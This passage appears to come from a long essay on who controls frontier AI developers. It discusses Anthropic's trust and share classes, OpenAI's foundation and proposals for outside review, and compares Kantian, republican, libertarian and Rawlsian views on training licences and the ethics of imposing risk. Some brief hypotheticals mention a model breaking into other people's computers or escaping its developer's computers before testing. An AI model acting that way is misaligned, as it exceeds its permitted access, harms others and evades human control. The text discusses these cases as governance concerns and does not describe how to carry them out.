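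Anthropic divides control among five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe this structure based on the company's filings.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
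| A | Investors, including the public | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic explains that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees can remove the directors they elected, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) noted in October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trustees therefore had no working majority on the board until they filled the seat.

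The trust's power also depends on who can overrule it. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October gave other shareholders no way to do so, but loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement did. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees can resist the founders only while enough employees side with the trustees.

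Delaware law leaves the public almost no way to enforce the company's mission. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth roughly $22 billion, so the listing greatly increased the number of people who could bring such a case. But they are still investors, and directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it will usually win. Anyone else must rely on other laws. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

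Outsiders can see more since the listing, because a listed company must publish its accounts and explain who controls it. The prospectus also showed how closely the founders remain involved. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

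Anthropic's stated purpose is also very broad. Willison (2026) quotes its certificate: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Directors could use this purpose to justify releasing a model early, so that patients benefit sooner, or withholding it. Williams's requirement of a defined purpose is meant to restrict the people in charge, but Anthropic's purpose restricts them very little.

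### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, on terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the equity and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

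These powers look stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, but almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business when the reorganisation took effect. A director who has approved a release for the business is a poor judge of it for the foundation. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage in enforcement, because the two attorneys general published the terms and can act against the company if it breaks them. They are public officials with no financial stake in it. Anthropic never had to make such an agreement because it did not begin as a charity. However, OpenAI's users and people at risk from its models cannot enforce the terms themselves and have to persuade an attorney general to act.

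### A veto for employees

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that changing who controls AI developers is more promising than regulating them from outside. Car regulators know what a car is for and can require seat belts, but AI developers keep changing what their models do and how they build them, so regulators always learn about the changes too late. Employees know the most, but confidentiality agreements have often kept them from speaking publicly.

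Ferreras's remedy is a board with two chambers, one for investors and one for employees. Together they would choose the top managers, and each could veto major strategic decisions. She compares a company run only by shareholders to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons. Large German companies already give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, but the investors choose the chair, who breaks ties. Under Ferreras's scheme, investors could not use a tie-breaking vote to override employees.

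Employees would often notice dangers before anyone else, and a veto would make managers listen. But they might not use it for the public's benefit. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the staff, many of whom had a financial interest in the company, threatened to leave, and he returned within days. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, employees' votes could help the founders overrule the one body whose members have no financial stake. Employee representation also cannot satisfy Kant's theory, because employees have no more authority than shareholders to decide what risks everyone else must accept. It is easier to justify as a protection for the employees themselves, which is how Williams defends unions.

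### A constitution for the model

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave and instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall praises the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time, and nothing comparable binds the company. He makes the same point about OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI principles, and it applies equally to safety policies that a company can change on its own. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly objects that a private company's principles for its model do not come from any political community.

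Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution that could make his successors do the same. After Frederick died in 1786, the Prussian censor condemned Kant's writings on religion in the 1790s.

A published constitution lets users compare the model's behaviour with what the company promised, so it goes some way towards publicity. But it still leaves users dependent on the company's goodwill.

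As a modest start, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only task would be to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. A vote of its members or a petition from employees could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. The proposal would give outsiders a real power, but Hall does not say who would choose the members. If the company chose them, the board would have much the same weakness as the trust.

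### Expertise and speed

The companies defend internal control by arguing that outsiders know too little and act too slowly. In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control also protects safety work from investors who want faster returns. Hall accepts part of the companies' argument, saying that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models.

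Expertise qualifies people to estimate a risk, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. Kant similarly thought the government could take an interest in how university faculties trained doctors, because doctors serve a public need, but that scholars should judge scientific questions for themselves. On this model, a developer's engineers could choose the tests, and a public body would decide what results are good enough.

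The need for speed is a better argument for letting a company stop a model than for letting it release one. If a model starts breaking into other people's computers, the staff must be able to shut it down without asking anyone, but a release is seldom so urgent. Moran reports that Amodei has urged the whole industry to slow down, and that he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Rejecting a 90-day review as too slow would seem inconsistent with that view.

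Anthropic's stronger reply is that a company that slows down alone loses to its rivals. According to Zvi, Anthropic makes this claim in its prospectus and indicates that it will not slow down alone. Yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Investors and the public cannot tell which statement Anthropic would act on if a rival were about to overtake it. And "political pressure" could include a demand from an elected legislature, which on Kant's account has the authority that the founders lack.

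Hall suggests that a developer could promise to accept outside review as soon as its main competitors do the same. This would address the worry about rivals only if someone checked that every company kept the promise and could penalise any that did not, and no developer would trust a competitor to do this.

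## Republican, libertarian and Rawlsian principles compared

If developers do not trust one another to check that a shared promise is kept, someone else must check. Kant assigns this work to public institutions because he holds that nobody may decide alone what others must accept. Other traditions start from different principles. Republicans object to power that nobody can restrain, libertarians defend property and contract, and followers of John Rawls ask whether a society's main institutions are fair. The choice among these principles affects which bodies should have power over a developer and when they may use it.

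### Republicans on unchecked power

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary republicanism (unrelated to the American party) draws mainly on the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit, and its central value is non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) uses Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

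Pettit argues from the case of a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, yet he will watch his master's moods and avoid annoying him, because the master could interfere at any moment. Pettit concludes that people can be unfree without any interference. He also thinks some interference leaves people free. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard, and a law can restrict citizens without dominating them if they can challenge and change it.

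Pettit's idea of non-domination resembles Kant's idea of independence, but Kant treated independence as a constraint on what anyone may do, while Pettit treats non-domination as a goal for institutions to promote. Unlike a Kantian, a republican who follows Pettit could therefore accept a regulator with some arbitrary power over a few companies if it freed millions of people from a worse power.

Most of Hamilton's examples come from advertising and social media, but one involves a frontier AI developer. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to end the campaign. Hamilton concedes that this may seem reasonable, but he objects that a company decided on its own whether such a candidate could run, and voters had no say.

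One could answer that Miller was free to try another company's model. Hamilton rejects a similar reply about social media, partly because users lose a great deal by leaving and partly because those who leave still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. The first reason is weaker for chatbots, since a user can often switch to a rival within minutes, but the second is stronger because a model can affect people who have never used it and so have no account to close.

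Pettit's definition fits deliberate harm better than accidents. He counts interference as unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model makes no such attempt. A republican can still object to the developer's power to decide what strangers will be exposed to, but the theory is less useful for judging the accident itself.

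Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, examines AI systems in services such as healthcare and finds three sources of domination. Developers make the decisions, technical limits such as the opacity of the models make it hard to hold anyone accountable for those decisions, and economic and legal arrangements strengthen developers while weakening the people affected. If she is right, making the models fully explainable would remove only part of the problem. A hospital patient might learn why the system ranked her low on a waiting list and still have nobody to complain to.

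Republicans have traditionally equated freedom with having no master, not even "a benevolent and protective despot", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a single private firm made the decision without public deliberation and could have made the opposite decision in the same way.

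Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, reaches a similar conclusion without being a republican. He asks of any power to govern whether its holders use it for the right ends, follow proper procedures, and have a right to it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, does well on the first two questions. Lazar thinks it fails the third because the company created it unilaterally. He also argues that developers who try to align their models with human values address only the first question. Yet he does not want to abolish this sort of power, because people will not give up the technology and somebody has to set the rules for its use.

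Republicans look for ways to make power answerable. Pettit lists three: protecting the weak against the resources of the strong, regulating how the strong use those resources, and giving the weak new resources of their own. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, develop the third. They argue that people can contest a company's decisions only if they can organise, they have independent sources of information, and the company does not hold all the relevant powers. For example, a patients' association might learn from an outside audit that a medical model fails on rare diseases, pool its members' money and take the case to a body that the developer does not control. Hamilton adds that some of these bodies must be supranational, because a company can affect a country whose government has no power over it.

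The main difficulty is that a regulator strong enough to check a developer may itself dominate. It would need access to unreleased models and the power to stop work on them. Officials who could use that power at will would dominate the company and, through it, everyone who relies on its products. Stanger describes something like this in the United States, where, under an executive order of June 2026, developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency selects the models by a classified process, and the government will not publish the detailed rules. Stanger complains that there is no appeal. The framework is voluntary, so a developer can in principle refuse, but republicans would find it hard to defend a compulsory scheme with the same secrecy.

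Republicans reply that courts, elections and published reasons can control the regulator. But judges and voters have power too, and a large enough group could always combine to overrule whatever restrains it. Lazar thinks that nobody can eliminate the possibility of arbitrary interference and that trying to would be undesirable, so he prefers to reduce its probability. Some republicans answer that freedom requires protection only against realistic threats. That seems right, but it brings them closer to Lazar, because somebody must then judge how likely a particular abuse is, and a developer with a long record of restraint could cite that record in its favour.

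### Libertarians on property and liability

Libertarians start with what people own. John Locke held that each person owns himself and his labour, and can acquire unclaimed things by working on them, provided he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. In his account, people set up governments because without one they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and reliable enforcement. Kant saw similar defects, but thought property was only provisional until a state confirmed it. Locke thought people already owned their property fully, so a government that takes it without their consent defeats its own purpose.

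In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick set out a theory of entitlement. A person is entitled to a thing if she acquired it justly from nature, or received it by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. The theory also requires that past injustices be corrected. Whether a holding is just depends on its history, not on the overall pattern of distribution. In Nozick's example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money, Nozick argues, Chamberlain is entitled to it now, however unequal the result.

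By Nozick's reasoning, a developer that raised its money from willing investors, bought its chips and hired its engineers by contract is entitled to the model they produce. If it trained the model on stolen books, it owes the authors something under the principle of correction. But it does not owe the public a share of the profits, or even access to the model. Nozick discusses a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher leaves nobody worse off than if he had never invented it, so he does not breach Locke's proviso. A developer that bought up every advanced chip would have a weaker case, because it would be more like Nozick's owner of the only water hole in a desert.

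The libertarian theory calls for a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. It has police and courts but no agency that inspects AI models in advance. A developer may build what it likes until it violates someone's rights, and then the victim can sue. This arrangement is attractive because officials don't have to guess which model will prove dangerous and don't acquire the powers that worry republicans. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it does also has a reason to prevent it.

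That incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and the developer's total assets *A* are less than *H*, the public faces an expected loss of *pH* but the developer expects to pay only *pA*. For example, if a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $20 billion and the expected payment is $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $4 billion and halves the risk would save the public $10 billion in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $500 million in expected damages. A developer that considered only its own costs would not buy the safeguard, and damages paid after an accident could not compensate the people it killed.

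Libertarians can consistently oppose limited liability towards strangers, which contract alone cannot create, so that investors would have to pay as well. But the investors might not have $20 trillion between them, and insurers can go bankrupt too. Courts could instead impose extra damages after small accidents, to reflect the larger ones that might have happened. That would restore some of the incentive to take care, but it would make the developer pay for harm it has not done, which fits badly with a theory about correcting actual wrongs. Nozick allowed some risky acts to be prohibited before they hurt anyone, so libertarians can support intervention before a disaster, but they would then be relying less on liability.

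### Rawls and the basic structure

Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. He thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the rights covered by the rule of law. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows social and economic inequalities only if they do the most for the worst-off members of society, a condition called the difference principle.

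These principles apply first to the basic structure, Rawls's name for the main social institutions taken together. Rawls started there partly because institutions such as property law and the organisation of the economy profoundly affect a person's prospects from birth. His other reason was that many individually fair transactions can add up to an unfair result, for instance when ordinary market dealings leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer. No single buyer or seller can foresee or prevent this, so background rules are needed to prevent it.

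*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) quotes a definition by Samuel Freeman on which the basic structure includes the institution of property and the laws that regulate markets and production. Company law and a statute on AI safety therefore fall within it. Rawls treated a company formed under those laws as an association, which may pursue its own ends as long as it obeys the rules. For example, a just society needs a tax system that takes account of the poor, but a grocer need not set her prices by the difference principle. A Rawlsian therefore looks to a legislature to set fair background rules, and to agencies and courts to apply them.

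Philosophers disagree about whether AI fits this division, and Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* describes both sides. Some hold that principles of justice should apply directly to the most capable models, or to the companies that train them, because AI is becoming part of so many economic and political practices. These models would have to promote equality, or their makers would have to consult the public. Others hold the traditional view that such principles apply to a technology only indirectly, through the institutions that use or regulate it.

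In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the basic structure should include AI because institutions already consist of people and technology acting on each other. He then applies Rawls's two reasons to AI. First, AI systems help to decide who gets bail, a loan or welfare payments, and these decisions profoundly affect people's lives. Second, the systems shape people's future options by judging their past choices, so small disadvantages can build up over time, which background rules should prevent. For example, if a lender's system labels a borrower risky, her loan becomes more expensive, which makes her more likely to default.

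Gabriel concludes that systems with these roles must satisfy Rawls's principles. Their operators need a justification that the public can examine and accept, and a company's private goals are not enough. Developers and operators should test the systems beforehand and explain their performance in plain language. The difference principle also requires operators to use the available design that does most for the worst off, not just one that improves on present practice.

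This argument works well for a welfare office that uses an algorithm. It is less clear what it requires of the company that trained the underlying model, which may not know how its customers will use it. The argument seems to support rules about what public bodies and banks may buy more directly than rules about training. Gabriel leaves open whether the principles cover AI systems outside the main social institutions. But he also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner to argue that citizens have a claim to be consulted about any technology with a large enough impact, whether or not it belongs to the basic structure, and this separate argument does apply to developers.

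Defenders of the traditional view sometimes point out that people can leave a company but not a state. According to *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016), the philosopher Abraham Singer cited employees' ability to leave as a reason to exclude corporate governance from the basic structure, but this does not settle the matter. Even if the argument works for employees, it does not apply to a stranger whom a developer's model might harm, because she never joined the company and so cannot leave it.

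The most serious objection to the traditional view is that it requires too little of developers while the law is incomplete. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) cites an old criticism of Rawls, that principles for the basic structure overlook the unethical conduct of individuals. A developer's decisions might affect people's prospects as much as a tax code does, but the principles do not directly rule out decisions that no statute covers. Rawls partly answered this criticism by holding that everyone has a duty to support just institutions and help create missing ones. Gabriel extends this duty to groups that build new technology. A developer would breach it by lobbying to defeat a fair safety law, but the duty gives much less guidance about how to train a model before such a law exists.

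### Democratic input from a company

Some developers have tried to fill the gap by running their own public consultations. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has held public forums on its policies. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) calls such experiments a promising start that could improve public involvement in critical decisions. Lechterman points out that, on the traditional view, they may instead illegitimately privatise public responsibilities.

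A private developer that consults the public about its model's rules is still doing work that belongs to a legislature. Suppose it invites 1,000 people to decide how much help the model may give with dangerous biology. If it follows their answer, these people have settled a question of public safety for millions of others who did not choose them and cannot remove them. If it disregards their answer, the company has settled the question alone. The exercise may also make a law less likely, because politicians can say that the public has already been consulted.

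The company also keeps control of the process. Cohen and Suzor observe that it chooses the participants and the questions and decides whether the recommendations are feasible. Companies often confine consultation to narrow matters such as the user interface and may leave out anything that would disturb their commercial plans.

A developer can reply that legislatures have not answered most of these questions, that its model has to follow some rule in the meantime, and that consulting people is better than guessing. This argument is persuasive for questions that the law can properly leave to a company, such as how politely a model should refuse a request. For risks to strangers, consultation can provide evidence of what people would accept, but it cannot give consent on their behalf. Consultation is easiest to defend as a stopgap, provided that the company defers to a public rule once there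 is one. The same condition applies to a developer's own risk limits under Kant's theory.

### A licence to train

A law requiring a licence for large training runs would test all of these principles. Suppose a legislature bans unlicensed runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that figure. An agency must grant the licence if the developer can protect the model's weights from theft, agrees to test the model at set stages and carries insurance. The agency publishes its reasons, and a developer can appeal against a refusal in court.

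The training licence goes further than the proposal Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026, because it applies before there is a model to test. As Stanger describes Hassabis's proposal, an industry-funded American standards body would test finished models, and passing would eventually become a condition of deployment.

A Kantian can accept the licensing law because it binds every developer on the same terms and stops a developer from deciding alone what danger others must bear. Refusing a licence is consistent with Kant's presumption that a person has wronged nobody until he does something wrong, because a refusal does not accuse anyone of a wrong. Kant's theory requires some public rule about serious dangers, but it does not require this particular law, and a legislature could choose a different one.

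Republicans have a stronger reason to support the licensing law, since it takes away a power that developers now exercise at will. They would also want members of the public, such as a residents' group or a union, to be able to challenge a licence that the agency grants too easily. The law lets a developer appeal against a refusal but gives the public no such right, so the agency and the developers could settle matters between themselves.

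A libertarian would normally reject the law, because the developer owns its chips and has paid for its electricity, and running a calculation violates nobody's rights. On this view, the state should wait until the model harms someone or there is evidence that a particular run is about to.

For a Rawlsian, the licensing law belongs to the basic structure, so the principles apply to it directly. Rawls did not count ownership of the means of production or unrestricted freedom of contract as basic liberties, so the law does not infringe a basic liberty merely by limiting what a company does with its chips. Whether training is protected speech is a separate, constitutional question. Under the difference principle, the law's economic effects also matter. The law is harder to justify if licensing delays cheap medical advice for people who cannot afford a doctor, and easier to justify if unlicensed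 development would put poor people out of work and enrich a few shareholders.

| View | Verdict | Main condition | Fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Permits the licence | A general law on equal terms, with an independent appeal | Whether training endangers others |
| Republican | Supports it | The public, as well as developers, can challenge the agency | Whether officials can act at will |
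| Libertarian | Opposes it | An exception for runs that threaten someone | Whether training is dangerous before release, and whether developers can pay for the harm |
| Rawlsian | Depends on its effects | Basic liberties stay secure and the worst off do as well as possible | Who gains and who loses from slower development |

The views reject the same abuses by a licensing agency, but for different reasons. If officials could grant licences to friends, or let the largest developers write criteria that no newcomer could meet, Kantians would object to the unequal terms, republicans to the arbitrary power, libertarians to the state-made monopoly, and Rawlsians to the denial of fair opportunity.

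Holding the facts fixed helps show whether the remaining disagreement is about principles or facts. In a first case, training is harmless until release, and every developer could pay for any harm its model did afterwards. The libertarian still rejects the licence. The Kantian now has little reason to want it, because on the Kantian view force is justified only against a hindrance to freedom, and harmless training hinders nobody. The republican might still worry about the power that the finished model would give its owner, although a rule about using the model would address that worry better. The Rawlsian could support the licence if it spread the benefits of AI more widely. The disagreement in this case is about principles, and Kant is closer to Nozick than to Rawls.

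Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that no company could pay for, perhaps because the model could escape the developer's computers before anyone tested it. All four views can then justify stopping the run, although a follower of Nozick might want the state to compensate the developer. Much of the public argument between libertarians and supporters of licensing is therefore about how dangerous training is.

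In practice nobody knows the probability of harm, and the principles differ on who has to prove what. A libertarian expects the state to show that a training run threatens somebody's rights before interfering. A Kantian holds that a legislature may decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, as it does when it sets a speed limit without proving that each fast driver would have crashed. Republicans would place the burden of proof on whoever holds unchecked power, which at present is usually the developer.

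The threshold causes a similar disagreement. Computation is only a rough sign of danger, so the law might cover a very large weather model and miss a smaller one that excels at designing pathogens. The libertarian considers this unjust to the weather forecasters, who have threatened nobody. The other three can accept it as an ordinary drawback of a general rule, provided that forecasters can get an exemption and the legislature revises the threshold when it proves a bad guide.

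## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk without consent

The dispute over a licence to train depended largely on how dangerous training is, but agreement on the danger would not settle whether a developer wrongs people by putting them at risk when no harm results. Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping someone commit mass murder, and nobody ever uses it that way. Philosophers call such a release a risk imposition, meaning a choice to expose other people to a chance of harm.

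### How small a risk can violate a right

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance is enough, almost all action is forbidden, because anyone who drives to work or runs a railway might kill a stranger. But if risk alone never violates rights, people have no protection until they are harmed. A man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour without violating her rights, as long as the chamber turned out to be empty.

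Under one compromise, an act violates a person's rights once the expected harm to her (its probability multiplied by its size) reaches a fixed amount. Nozick replies that the natural-rights tradition has no way to choose the amount, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If losing a penny for certain is enough, an expected loss of a penny should be enough too. If a death is valued at $10 million, for illustration, any risk of death above one in a billion would be a violation, and driving past a pedestrian may well carry more risk than that. Nozick suggests that a better theory might draw the line on grounds other than probability, but he admits that nobody has produced one.

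Nozick then says the law could ban a risky act, permit it if the person who does it compensates anyone he harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. He thinks the last option is the fairest but would cost too much to run. If a death is valued at $10 million, the compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of dying is $10. A developer that imposed that risk on all 8 billion people would owe $80 billion, but hardly anyone would sue for $10. Nozick notices the same problem with pollution that costs each American 20 cents, and suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

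Nozick also asks whether people who stop someone from taking a risk must compensate that person. He thinks they must compensate an epileptic whom they forbid to drive, because almost everyone drives and life is hard without a car. But he thinks they owe nothing to a factory owner whom they forbid to use a cheap but dangerous process, because losing one's most profitable option is not a special disadvantage. A developer that has to cancel a training run but can still sell its other models looks more like the factory owner, so it has little basis under Nozick's principle for claiming its lost profits.

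Someone also has to decide which dangerous activities are valuable enough to allow. Nozick observes that mining can endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, and that without a state nobody has the authority to permit one and forbid the other. He tried to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's natural rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. If Warren is right, a libertarian still needs to explain who may decide which dangerous activities to allow.

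### A right that can give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that Nozick's problem looks insoluble only to someone who thinks rights are absolute. He accepts Thomson's view that a person can permissibly infringe a right and still owe something afterwards, as in the case of the starving man and the pie. He proposes that everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. Infringing this right is permissible if the person at risk consents, or if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on her.

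McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying probability and harm, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm. Very little good is enough to justify a Sunday drive. Speeding requires a stronger reason, such as having a critically injured passenger, and normally nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation. This view applies the sliding version of the threshold view to chances of harm.

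McCarthy objects that a right against only high risks would not cover small risks imposed on many people. In his example, Smith wants to avoid paying for the safe disposal of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a 1 in 1 million risk. Poisoning the river is much worse, because the expected number of deaths is one rather than a hundred-thousandth. But if a 1 in 1 million risk is too low to count, poisoning the river infringes nobody's rights. The example matters for frontier AI because a developer can impose a risk on billions of people that seems negligible to each of them.

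McCarthy's theory also explains why the law may act before anyone gets hurt. If imposing an unjustified risk already infringes a right, the state can use proportionate force to stop it. The theory explains compensation less well, since people who are put at risk but not harmed seldom receive any money. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* suggests that negligence law combines a right against certain kinds of risk with a duty to pay only when the risk causes harm.

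McCarthy leaves open how much good is enough to justify imposing a risk, and whether at least one person must gain more than the person at risk loses. These gaps matter little for a Sunday drive but a great deal when a company weighs its own product against other people's lives, because the theory provides a formula without specifying who should apply it.

### Risks that people share

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to face risks from others, but he sets a stricter condition for exceptions, which is that the risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because a pedestrian who faces danger from lorries also eats the food they deliver. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had earlier imagined a similar bargain, in which each person accepts normal risks from others in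 return for imposing the same risks on them. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident never gets to impose those risks in return.

Frontier AI fits this model badly at present. Members of the public do not impose comparable risks on developers, and a farmer without electricity may share the danger of a catastrophe but receive almost none of the benefits. A developer could argue that cheaper medicines will reach her eventually. On Hansson's view, they would have to reach her in particular, and an average gain for humanity would not be enough.

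Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a principle is acceptable only if nobody affected could reasonably reject it. They disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after its outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine would save each of a million children from going deaf in one ear but would kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Judged beforehand (*ex ante*), the vaccine is in each child's interest, so nobody has grounds to refuse it. Judged afterwards (*ex post*), the child who dies has a far stronger complaint than any child who would have gone deaf in one ear. Because contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, giving the vaccine would be wrong on the *ex post* view.

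Scanlon originally held the *ex post* version, which judges by outcomes, while Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* version. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. The *ex post* version makes most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large project will kill somebody, but it is unclear how a fully *ex ante* version differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the *ex ante* version cannot explain why the eventual victims should receive compensation. If the risk was fair to the child when the doctor vaccinated her, she seems to have no complaint when the vaccination goes badly.

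These disagreements matter most for disasters that kill some people and spare others, such as an attack on one city. If a model might kill everyone, no survivors benefit from the victims' bad luck, and the main question is whether the risk is worthwhile for each person. People will reasonably disagree about that. A patient with a year to live might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for faster research, while a healthy twenty-year-old would have good reason to refuse.

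### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. He finds three differences, all of which he thinks strengthen Altman's duty of restraint: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, but this does not settle whether the decision was right, just as a safe landing would not show that the driver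 was right to take the risk.

Zero risk is impossible, so the question becomes where to draw the line. Häggström would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing a street. A risk of one in a million is different:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses makes sense.

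The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, arguing that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from some of them. Häggström does not give his own number but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

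He also warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

so humanity would be slightly more likely to die out than to survive. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 equally risky releases would require each to carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The figure of 8,000 deaths assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, and it leaves out future generations and any lives that AI might save. *Risk Ethics* points out that such calculations also don't distinguish between endangering oneself and endangering someone else. The 51% figure assumes that the risks are equal and independent. If the only danger were a 2% chance that a flaw shared by every model would prove fatal at the first release, releasing 34 more models would not raise the total risk. But later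 models may be more dangerous because they are more capable.

People also disagree about the probability to put into these formulas. Häggström reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, while other people think it negligible. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that even a low estimate from experts needs some allowance for error. If experts put a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the real figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the experts are wrong.

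### Consent and the veto

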